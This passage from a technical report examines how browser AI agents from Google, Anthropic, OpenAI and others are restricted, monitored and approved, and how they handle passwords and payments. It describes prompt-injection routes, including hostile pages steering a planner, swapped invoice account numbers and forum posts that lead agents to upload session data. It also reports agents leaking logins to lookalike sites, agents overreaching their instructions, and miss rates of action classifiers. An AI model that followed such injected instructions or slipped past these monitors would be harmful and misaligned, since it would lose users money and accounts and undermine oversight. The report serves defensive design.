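5. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, a model that checks actions against the user's goal has to approve it before Chrome adds the origin and starts the navigation.

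For the York trip, the agent could have read-only access to the user's calendar and read-write access to the rail site. It could then copy the meeting date into the rail site but not change anything in the calendar.

The benefit grows with the number of sites. With *r* read-only origins and *w* read-writable ones, data can pass from one origin to another along

*w*(*r* + *w* − 1)

different routes, because each writable origin can receive data from every other origin in the sets. If a task uses four sites and only one is writable, there are 3 routes. If all four are writable, there are 12.

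Google's first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in January and February 2026 are consistent with this, since Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins. Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* in August that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but he didn't mention a separate read-only set. A deployer should therefore assume that Chrome may still show the agent content from unrelated origins until Google states, or a test shows, that it doesn't.

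Even the full design would leave gaps. The gating function doesn't read hostile pages, but the planner that proposes origins to it does. An attacker could get the planner to propose an origin that sounds relevant, such as the user's webmail during a search for invoices. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision resists malicious input. The origin sets also can't allow access to a business meeting while blocking a medical appointment in the same calendar. Google treats the boundary as a security feature and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach.

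### How Anthropic changed its rule for financial sites

Anthropic first blocked its Chrome extension from financial sites and later had it ask the user instead. When Anthropic introduced the extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, it blocked access to financial services, adult content and pirated content (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same restriction at the time.

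Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site, but the other two blocks remain. The change probably came in 2026, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner's paper from early that year still describes banking sites as completely blocked. However, they cite Anthropic's guidance for this and don't report testing a banking site.

Anthropic gives no reason for the change. It may have become more confident in its defences. In its own tests during the pilot, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time with the new defences on, and it now reports less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two figures appear to come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much the defences have improved.

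Anthropic still strongly advises users not to manage financial accounts or investments with Claude in Chrome. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also prohibits purchases, financial transactions and trades, whatever permissions the user has given. A user can ignore the advice and let Claude look up a balance on a bank's site, but Claude isn't supposed to send money. The guide doesn't explain whether the extension's code enforces that limit or it depends on the model's training.

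The two documents also differ on entering sensitive data. The safety article lists it as prohibited, while the permissions guide allows it with the user's explicit approval. An administrator can test which is true with a dummy account.

The new rule makes the agent more useful to people who want help with their bank statements. It also moves the decision from Anthropic to the user, who might approve a visit to the bank's website that a hostile page prompted. A company that preferred the old rule can restore it for the banks it knows about by adding them to its blocklist.

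### Current rules in ChatGPT, Comet and Copilot

OpenAI's desktop browser asks for permission before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed that host or chosen a more permissive setting. The Chrome extension does the same, but approval there gives the agent more access because the agent works in the user's signed-in Chrome. The user can allow a host for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. A setting called "always allow browser content" turns off these prompts for every website, and OpenAI labels it an elevated risk.

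Atlas used to pause on financial sites to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI's guide to the Chrome extension doesn't mention such a pause, so the extension may not have one. Users who relied on it can add their bank to the extension's blocklist.

Perplexity's Comet lets users block tasks on chosen sites or turn off the assistant's web actions, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that Comet also asks before signing in to an account or making a purchase. Morales explains in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* that company administrators can control the assistant's actions and its access to specific domains.

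Copilot in Edge has the most restrictive default of the three. In October 2025, that default, Balanced Mode, let the agent use sites on a curated list and required the user's approval for any other. Strict Mode required approval for every site. A later forum guide, *Allow or Block Sites for Browse with Copilot in Microsoft Edge*, describes the curated list as still in use. Microsoft also blocks adult and gambling sites and advises against using the agent for banking, stock trading or tasks that involve credit card details.

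A curated list can still include shops and travel sites with checkouts. The agent is allowed to work on a listed site, but some of that site's pages may be too risky.

### A policy for collecting invoices

Berschadski suggests that finance teams could have Chrome's agent sign in to several billing platforms and collect PDF invoices. OpenAI gives a similar example for its cloud browser. This job can bring the agent close to account, payment and credential pages, even though it looks harmless.

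Suppose a self-employed designer asks an agent to "collect last month's invoices". Of the 12 invoices, seven are in suppliers' billing portals, three arrived by email and two are in the order history of an office supplies shop. The agent works in a separate browser profile, where the designer has signed in only to the portals and the shop, and an allowlist covers those sites.

| Page | Rule | What the designer loses |
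|---|---|---|
| Billing portal | Allow, with downloads but no uploads | No invoices, but each new supplier needs adding to the list |
| Webmail | Block | Three emailed invoices |
| Bank transfer page | Block | Automatic checks on which invoices are paid |
| Shop checkout | Block, but keep the order history readable | Automatic reordering |
| Password reset | Block | Automatic recovery when a sign-in fails |

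The agent can collect nine of the 12 invoices under this policy. The designer has to find the three in the inbox.

Read-only access to webmail would recover those three, but it would also show the agent any reset links and one-time codes that arrived. A better solution is to forward messages from known suppliers to a separate mailbox that no other account uses for password recovery, and let the agent open that mailbox. A forwarded invoice could still contain hostile instructions, but the mailbox would hold no codes to steal. The designer would have to set up the forwarding and update it for new suppliers.

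Blocking the bank's site doesn't stop the agent from collecting invoices, but it does stop it from matching them to payments. If the bank's statements and transfer form share an origin, a site rule can't allow one without the other. The designer can instead download a statement and give the agent the file, keeping the bank's site blocked so that the agent can't reach the transfer form.

The shop is the hardest case because its order history and checkout are probably on the same origin. With a page detector, the agent can read the order history and stop at the checkout. The policy must also keep the agent out of any shopping assistant on the site, since Amazon's assistant completed a purchase in one demonstration. With site rules alone, the designer has to either block the shop, which would reduce the agent's total by two invoices to seven, or allow it and risk an unwanted order. Removing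 the saved card from the shop account would be a reasonable compromise if the shop has no other way to charge the designer.

A portal's password reset page is probably also on an allowed origin, so blocking it requires a page detector. If the detector misses the page, blocking webmail still gives some protection, because the agent can request a reset but can't open the emailed link. The drawback is that if a session expires overnight, the agent stops and the designer finds the job unfinished in the morning.

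Suppose one supplier's invoice contains an instruction to send money to a new account. The agent isn't signed in to the bank, which isn't on its allowlist, and it can't open the shop's checkout. But it is still signed in to the billing portals, where it could change the designer's contact address or cancel a service. The site rules permit both, so preventing them requires checking each action.

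## Approving and supervising what the agent does

After a site rule allows the agent into a billing portal, the user still needs some control over what it does there. The user can approve individual steps, watch the agent work, complete the last step themselves or read a record of its actions afterwards. A second model can also check each action before the browser carries it out.

### Confirming a single action

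A confirmation pauses the agent until the user approves its next step. Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI tested the need for confirmations by running the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday requests, such as purchases and email management (*Operator System Card*, 2025). The model made 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

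Confirmation requests work only if the model recognises that a step needs one. On 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, asked in 91.0%, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), though OpenAI considers that figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions, asking before every financial transaction and every change to sharing permissions in the test, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

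OpenAI ran these tests itself, on products it has since withdrawn. The tests measured how often the model failed to ask for approval during ordinary work. They did not measure whether an attacker could make it skip that request, as Zenity did with Atlas.

The software must also handle a user who doesn't answer. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent could sometimes continue when the user gave no feedback. That may be acceptable for a choice between two restaurants, but the software should treat silence at a payment prompt as a refusal.

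### Required watching

For some sites, OpenAI also required the user to be present. In Operator, Watch Mode paused the agent on sites such as webmail when the user became inactive or left the page. The user then saw a message with the site's name and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". In ChatGPT agent, Watch Mode turned on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

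Watch Mode can detect that the user has left, but not whether a user at the screen understands what the agent is doing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites one study in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and another in which supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to users having to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's choices, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences.

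OpenAI's current cloud browser, by contrast, lets the agent continue after the user closes the computer. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but OpenAI's guide describes no equivalent of Watch Mode. The user therefore depends on the agent to stop at the right moments, because the user may not be there to notice when it doesn't.

### Taking over the final step

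In a takeover, the agent hands the browser back to the user, who completes the step. Parker shows Chrome's agent stopping at a shop's payment page with a "Take over task" button. If the agent can't click "Pay", it can't misinterpret an approval, and the user sees the real page instead of a description of it. Takeover can also keep secrets from the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the product took no screenshots while the user was in control.

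Any mistakes the agent made earlier, such as a ticked insurance box, are still in the order, so the user should check the basket, address and total before placing it.

Handing over control can also fail for technical reasons. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the cloud browser sometimes prompted the reviewer to take over when its interface had frozen. If the user can't take over, the agent should leave the task unfinished rather than take a step it had left to the user.

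### Reading the log

Chrome's agent lists its steps in a work log as it goes, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. According to Berschadski, Chrome's history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background. A user who finds an unfamiliar site marked this way can tell that the agent opened it, rather than another person.

A log of the agent's actions can help someone notice a problem sooner, although it can't reverse a bank transfer. If an agent has changed an account's recovery email, a user who finds out the same evening may still be signed in and able to change it back.

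For business customers of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's compliance logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. An administrator investigating a changed recovery email could have read the employee's request there, but not found the click that made the change. Before deploying an agent, a company should have it change a setting on a dummy account, then check whether the log records the change.

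More detailed records create a privacy problem. A screenshot that proves which account the agent paid may also show the user's balance. ChatGPT agent kept its browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, between the planner and the browser. After the planner proposes an action, the critic receives metadata about the action, but not the unfiltered page content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

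The critic should be good at stopping actions unrelated to the task. But it has the same weakness as Chrome's gating function for origins, because a hijacked planner may propose an action that looks relevant.

Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a plumber's £240 invoice, and a fraudster has replaced the account number on it. The agent opens the user's bank and enters the plumber's name, £240 and the fraudster's account number. The site, the amount and the type of action all match the request, so the critic has no basis for blocking the payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In this example, that information is on an older invoice or in the bank's list of saved payees.

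A developer could deal with this case by letting the agent pay only saved payees. The rule would block payments to the fraudster's account even if no model detected the fraud, but the user would have to add each new tradesperson personally.

### Claude's action classifier

Claude in Chrome uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. Before Claude opens a new site or enters text, the classifier compares the action with the user's original request. Anthropic says this is the same mechanism used by auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent.

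Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes that mechanism. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands Claude is trying to run. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving a bad action, and removes the content Claude has read so that hostile text doesn't reach the classifier. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

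The browser version of Claude's classifier can also use the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's safety guide. This could help it read a button's label or the payee's name. But the screenshot can also expose the classifier to hostile text on the page, which Google's design keeps from its critic.

Even with the screenshot, the classifier would have nothing to compare the fraudster's account number with. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in Claude Code, where the classifier can't tell whether Claude got an identifier from a real search or invented it. Anthropic's rules prohibit Claude in Chrome from making payments, but the same problem could arise when Claude enters a new contact address in a supplier's portal.

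The classifier can also misjudge what the user agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Asking a browser agent to "sort out my subscriptions" leaves it similarly unclear whether the agent may cancel one.

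Some of those misses resulted from reducing interruptions for users. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced the false blocks to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. These figures come from an earlier version for programming, so they are not current miss rates for Claude in Chrome. A developer who adapts the design for bank pages might prefer to use the stricter first stage alone and accept the interruptions.

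### Automatic approval becomes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude in Chrome so that it no longer needed the user's approval for every action and could go ahead with those that passed its safety check. The new mode, "Automatically approve", is the default in the extension's newer side panel, and users can switch back to "Manually approve". A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) said that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week.

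In the older mode, the user could approve a plan like the one in the Google Drive attack instead of approving every click. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude would then work within that plan and ask again before sensitive steps.

When an action is blocked in the new mode, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it returns to asking about each step. According to the guide, Claude still needs explicit permission in every mode before it changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters potentially sensitive information. These include several of the steps that matter most on account pages. A third mode, "Skip all approvals", has no automated check on actions, so it is unsuitable for a browser with signed-in accounts.

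Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people stop reading prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic concedes, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read a plan more closely than a single command, or find more in it that they want to change.

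The objection is that Anthropic has replaced the user's judgement with that of another fallible model. If the reviewer and the agent are both Claude models, they may also share misunderstandings. Anthropic doesn't claim the check is perfect, and tells users to supervise closely, or consider returning to manual approval, for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. It describes auto mode in Claude Code as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure.

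### How well people check prompts

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that people often fail to review an agent's actions carefully. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

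The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Adding these people to the classifier would have made little difference. They caught only six commands that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to bank transfers. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and had less to lose than a person whose own savings are at risk. A programming command is also harder to read than "Send £240". Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default, and its report doesn't describe a comparison with clearer or less frequent prompts. The decline over a session is the most useful result for assessing browser agents, because it comes from people who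 did the same kind of work throughout.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied tasks much closer to everyday browsing. The 113 participants did not work in software, and each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user. A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

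| | Decided every action | Model referred some | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions. The second group's model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, yet people approved almost half of them. Among those who decided every action, 35.3% let the agent read their bank transactions and 32.4% let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

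Fatigue is a weak explanation because the first group answered only 18 prompts in just over two minutes. Some participants may have thought the lounge pass was a good idea, especially as it cost them nothing. A prompt can't protect users from an unnecessary purchase they are happy to approve, but it could remind them that they never asked for it.

The third group's rules settled little in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked for. They chose it about as often for money (31 of 35 cases) as for deletion (29 of 35). Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than it looks from the percentages.

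Frequent prompts can also drive people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Robb's "Always" setting in the Marketplace case also let a browser agent act without review.

A record of approvals is also poor evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that programmers may keep approving because they are tired or have a deadline. A product that learned from those clicks could treat hurried approvals as standing permission to spend the user's money.

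Attackers could exploit the same habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may still be supervising the agent, but interrupting it won't stop a payment that has already gone through.

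### How many prompts a user can answer

The following workload is invented. A person gives an agent 20 tasks a day, and each task takes 30 actions. If the agent asks about every action, the user gets

20 × 30 = 600 prompts a day.

If it asks only about two consequential steps in each task, such as submitting an order and sending a message, the user gets

20 × 2 = 40 prompts a day.

Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, 600 prompts would take 80 minutes and 40 would take a little over five minutes. The user who approves every action would also go past 50 prompts during the second task. By that point, Anthropic's testers were catching only about one dangerous command in 20.

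The shorter list is safe only if the software picks the right 40 steps. If it recognised 92% of them, as Operator did in OpenAI's test, it would miss about three a day. Fixed rules can catch some of the missed steps, for instance by requiring a prompt for any payment form or password change that the page detector finds.

An automated reviewer can check the other 560 actions. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured in its employees' use of Claude Code, then about twice a day the agent would have to find another route or ask the user. This combination seems better than full manual approval or automatic approval alone, because the user has time to read the prompts that involve money or account access.

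### What a useful confirmation shows

The prompt "Allow Claude to click?" gives the user no information about what the click will do. A more detailed request can still leave out information the user needs. In an example from OpenAI's Operator system card, the agent told the user that it had selected all the emails under a Gmail label and was about to delete them, but not how many there were or whether they could be recovered.

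For the plumber's invoice, the browser could fill in a confirmation like this:

| Detail | What the user sees | Where the browser gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The bank's exact host name | The address that will receive the form |
| Payee | The name and full account number, marked "new payee" | The form's current values and the bank's payee list |
| Amount | £240.00, including any fee | The form or the total on the page |
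| What becomes irreversible | "You may not be able to get this money back" | Fixed wording for bank transfers |

The "new payee" label gives the user a reason to compare the account number with an older invoice. For an account change, the prompt should show the old and new values side by side, so that an unfamiliar recovery email stands out. When the agent is about to share private information, the prompt should show the information itself and its destination. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar prompt, in which ChatGPT explains what it will share, where and why, and asks for approval immediately before it sends the data, even if the user has already approved the site or task.

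The browser should take these details from the page, not from the agent's summary. An agent that misread £240 as £24 would repeat the error in its summary, and a hijacked agent might describe the fraudster as the plumber. Even a shop's own assistant can misdescribe an order, as Rufus did. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat, so users should open the page itself before approving a payment in the chat.

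Approval must also apply to the exact action that the user saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the approved action differs from the one the software executes. To prevent this, the browser can follow four steps:

1. Stop the agent and read the destination, payee and amount from the page.
2. Show them in a window that neither the page nor the agent can change or click.
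3. Read the values again after the user approves, and ask again if any have changed.
4. Submit the form once, then discard the approval.

These steps work well on a genuine bank's site, where the form shows what the bank will do. A fraudulent shop can display £5 but charge the card £500 from its own server, where the browser can't observe the charge. On an unfamiliar site, the browser can verify the host name but not the amount that will be charged.

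## Supplying passwords and payments without giving them to the agent

A confirmation can show the user where a password or payment is about to go. But it gives little protection if the agent already has the password, because the agent can type it into a page that the software doesn't recognise as sensitive. Sending the secret to the site without passing it through the model is safer.

### One sign-in under three designs

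Suppose the agent has to sign in to the rail company's site to book the trip to York. In the simplest design, the user types the password into the chat:

1. The user's message carries the password to the company that runs the model.
2. The model reads the password along with the task and chooses to type it into the sign-in form.
3. The browser types it, and the rail site signs the user in.
4. The password stays in the conversation and in the agent's record of earlier steps.

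If a user types a password into a message, the model can use it like any other text. Malicious instructions in a review the agent reads later could lead it to type the password into a form on any site. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent not to type passwords into messages and to use takeover instead, which lets them control the browser and enter the password themselves.

With takeover, the user types the password on the sign-in page. If the product pauses its screenshots during this step, the password doesn't reach the model. But the user has to judge whether the page the agent chose is genuine, and someone called back just to type a password may not look closely at the address.

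OpenAI's cloud browser uses a variation on takeover. According to Notebookcheck, the agent stops at a login page and shows a form for the username, password and any two-factor code. Before the form appears, a separate model checks where the data is going and whether the page looks like phishing. The user can also inspect the address and a preview of the site's form. The credentials then go straight to the remote browser. Because a model does the phishing check, a good enough imitation might pass it.

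In the third design, a password manager fills in the form. Chrome's agent can do this with Google Password Manager. Chrome asks the user first, and Parker writes that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a settings page that lists the sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in. This permission lasts until the user removes it, so the list is worth checking from time to time.

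1Password for Claude asks for approval more often. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced it in July for Mac users, and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paid plans. According to 1Password, a sign-in works like this:

1. Claude reaches the sign-in page and asks 1Password for a login, naming the site. 1Password treats the request as an unproven claim and uses it only to find matching logins.
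2. 1Password's desktop app shows the user the request. The user can approve the suggested login, choose another or refuse.
3. The desktop app sends the approved login, encrypted, to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page.
5. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login. It then fills in the form, submits it and verifies that the submission went through.
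6. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields.
7. Claude starts reading the page again and learns only whether the sign-in worked.

The pause in step 4 matters because the password is briefly present in the page, and some agents can read the text behind a password field's dots. Claude still sees the login's title, username and saved websites, so the design doesn't hide which account the user has.

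An approval lasts for one agent session, up to a maximum of nine hours. During that time, the agent may be able to use the login again on the same site, for example when a settings page requires the password to change a recovery email. A deployer can use a dummy account to test whether the agent can do this.

### Why a lookalike page gets no password

A password manager stores each login with the websites it belongs to. If *S* is the set of websites saved with a login and *p* is the page asking for it, the manager fills in the form only if

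site(*p*) ∈ *S*.

The comparison uses the page's address, which the browser supplies, and ignores the page's contents. An exact copy of Amazon's sign-in page on another domain therefore gets no password, though it might fool a person or a model looking at it.

Password managers usually match sites more loosely than the same-origin policy does. A login saved on www.example.com may also work on accounts.example.com, which is convenient because companies often move their sign-in pages. Loose matching becomes a risk if outsiders can publish pages on one of the company's subdomains.

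The rule protects the user only if the manager refuses to fill in a password when the page doesn't match. If the user or agent can copy the password and paste it in, a lookalike page can still collect it. In 1Password's design, the user can choose a different login in the prompt, but the extension still won't fill it into a page that doesn't match. The rule also can't stop a hostile script on the genuine site from reading the password as the form is submitted. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts, and the risk is the same when a person signs in.

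### A separate agent for credentials

A developer might instead give the passwords to a separate AI agent and have the browsing agent ask it for a login. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested this arrangement in a simulated web environment. A dispatcher passed each task to a specialist, such as a shopping or social media agent, and only the Credential Manager agent could read the user's saved logins. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that had all the same tools.

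The user asked the system to reply to an email and visit the product link in it. The link led to an imitation of Amazon's sign-in page on ebuy.shop, a domain the researchers controlled. The user had a saved login for amazon.com but none for ebuy.shop. In the version with a team of agents, the social media agent opened the link, the shopping agent asked for the Amazon login, and the Credential Manager submitted it without checking the domain.

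Malla and Siby tested four models with both arrangements under three conditions. In the first condition, the agents had ordinary instructions. The second added security instructions, and the third made the agents write a plan before acting. With 12 runs of each combination, there were

4 × 2 × 3 × 12 = 288 runs.

The agents gave away the complete login in 241 runs (84%). In two more runs, they leaked only the username or only the password. The table shows how often they gave away the complete login under each arrangement.

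| Model | Single agent | Team with a Credential Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |

The separate agent made little difference with three of the models, but with GPT-5.4, leaks rose from 4 in 36 runs to 25. Malla and Siby attribute this to context lost as agents summarised the task for one another. When the request reached the Credential Manager, it no longer included any mention of a link from somebody's email.

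The security instructions reduced the GPT-5.4 team's leaks from 92% to 58%, but had little effect on the Claude models. Planning first also reduced the GPT-5.4 team's leaks to 58%, but the single agent using GPT-5.4 leaked four times, all when it planned first.

Even when the agent noticed that the page's title and address didn't match, it sometimes leaked a login. It pointed out the mismatch in five runs, but in three of those it found no login for ebuy.shop, looked for the Amazon one and submitted that.

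These percentages don't measure how often commercial products fail, because the researchers built the agents themselves, the user's own request sent every run to the hostile page, and newer models have since replaced all four. But the result does show that the agents lacked a check that the site matched a saved login. An ordinary password manager would have refused to fill in the form in every run, because no saved login matched ebuy.shop, whereas moving the passwords to another agent still leaves a model to decide where they go.

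### What passkeys add

With a passkey, there is no password for a lookalike page to collect. When the user registers one, the device or password manager creates a pair of keys. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user. To sign in, the site sends a random challenge, and the user's device returns the signature

Sign(private key, *a* ‖ SHA-256(*c*)).

Here *c* contains the challenge and the page's origin, *a* contains data about the site and the device, and ‖ means concatenation. The browser writes the origin into *c*, so the page can't falsify it. The browser also refuses to use an amazon.com passkey on ebuy.shop. An attacker who captured the signature couldn't use it for the next sign-in, because that sign-in has a new challenge.

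Passkeys therefore remove the main weakness of takeover, which is that the user has to spot a fake address. The user normally approves the sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN in a window that the web page doesn't control. But many sites still accept a password or an emailed link as a fallback, and a hijacked agent could try those. Deployers also can't assume that every agent supports passkeys. For example, 1Password's description of its Claude integration covers passwords and one-time codes but doesn't mention passkeys.

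### What remains exposed after sign-in

All of these designs leave the agent in a signed-in session. If a hostile review tells the agent to change the rail account's contact address, the agent doesn't need the password to do it unless the site asks for it again. 1Password states this limit explicitly and leaves the agent's behaviour after sign-in to the agent developer's safeguards.

An attacker may also steal the session itself. In a second experiment, Malla and Siby had an agent try to buy something from a shop whose checkout always failed with an error about session headers. The user had told the agent to look online for fixes. A forum post recommended downloading the session data and uploading it to a "Header Validation Service", which the researchers controlled. The agents uploaded all the session data in 32% to 64% of runs, depending on the model.

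The researchers' shop made this theft easier than usual by supplying the session data as a file. Many real sites hide their session cookies from scripts on the page. An agent with low-level access to the browser might still be able to read them, which is another reason to turn that access off.

An agent that can read the user's inbox can still see one-time codes that a site sends by email. Switching to codes generated by a password manager helps, because the manager can fill them in without showing them to the model. However, this puts the password and the code generator in the same vault, so an attacker who gets into it has both.

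The agent must also be kept from opening the password vault, which an agent did in Zenity's attack involving 1Password. 1Password's Agentic Mode now hides the extension's interface in any tab that an agent controls. It is on by default and works without the Claude integration. But it activates when a "compatible" agent takes over, so anyone using a different agent should check that it comes on. Because the mode applies to the extension, it is still sensible to block the agent from 1Password's website, where the user may be signed in.

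### Spending limits and single-use cards

Password filling doesn't cover payment. 1Password for Claude can't supply credit cards, and Chrome's agent may leave the final payment to the user. Users who want an agent to pay can limit how much money it can access.

Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, who recommends a separate account with a small balance and real-time alerts. Suppose the account holds a balance *B*, the bank limits each payment to *L*, and the agent could make *n* payments before the user noticed. The most the user can lose is

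min(*nL*, *B*),

provided the account has no overdraft. With £150 in the account and a £60 limit per payment, two bad payments could cost £120, and no number of them could cost more than £150.

The bank or card issuer has to enforce the spending limit, because a hostile page could override an instruction to the agent. This limit also applies when a fraudulent shop charges more than its page displayed.

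A single-use card number works for one payment, after which the issuer cancels it. If a copy later leaks from the agent's interaction history or the shop's customer records, a thief can't use it. Before that payment, however, anyone who has the number can use it. A number that the issuer has restricted in advance to one shop is safer, because no other shop can charge it.

These cards are sometimes inconvenient. A subscription stops when the shop tries to renew it, which is useful for a forgotten free trial but not for a phone contract. A hotel may also ask to see the card used for the booking.

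Neither measure controls what the agent buys. If the ticket to York costs £48 and the agent leaves the box for £9 insurance ticked, the £57 total is within a £60 limit. To stop that payment, someone has to compare the order with what the user wanted.

### One purchase under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for making that comparison and keeping evidence of it. Its main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. Google introduced AP2 in September 2025. When Google released version 0.2, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

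Suppose the user is at the computer and wants the £48 ticket. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent puts the ticket in the basket, and the rail company signs a checkout document with the ticket and price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from the user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers how the user will pay.
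4. A "trusted surface" displays the details. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved.
5. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the rail company, which compares the mandate with the current basket.
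8. The company's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
9. The rail company and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the rail company's signed checkout, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the checkout. If a hijacked agent replaced the ticket with a £480 season ticket, it would need a different checkout, whose hash would not match the one in the approved mandates.

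UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) describes how AP2 fits into a wider standard for agent shopping. It explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The rail company can use the checkout mandate to show that it sold what the user approved, while the payment companies can use the payment mandate to check that they are releasing money for that sale.

AP2 also lets the agent make a purchase while the user is away. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy the ticket when it goes on sale, for no more than £50. The user first signs "open" mandates containing the limits. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* lists possible limits on the payment, including a budget, allowed payees and a range of dates. When the agent finds a suitable ticket, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The companies then check the closed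 mandates against the user's limits.

| Document | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is away | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Rail company | Rail company | The ticket and price on offer |
| Open mandates | None needed | User | The limits the user approved |
| Closed mandates | User | Agent | Approval of this ticket and payment |
| Checkout receipt | Rail company | Rail company | Whether the company accepted the order |
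| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor | Whether the processor accepted the payment |

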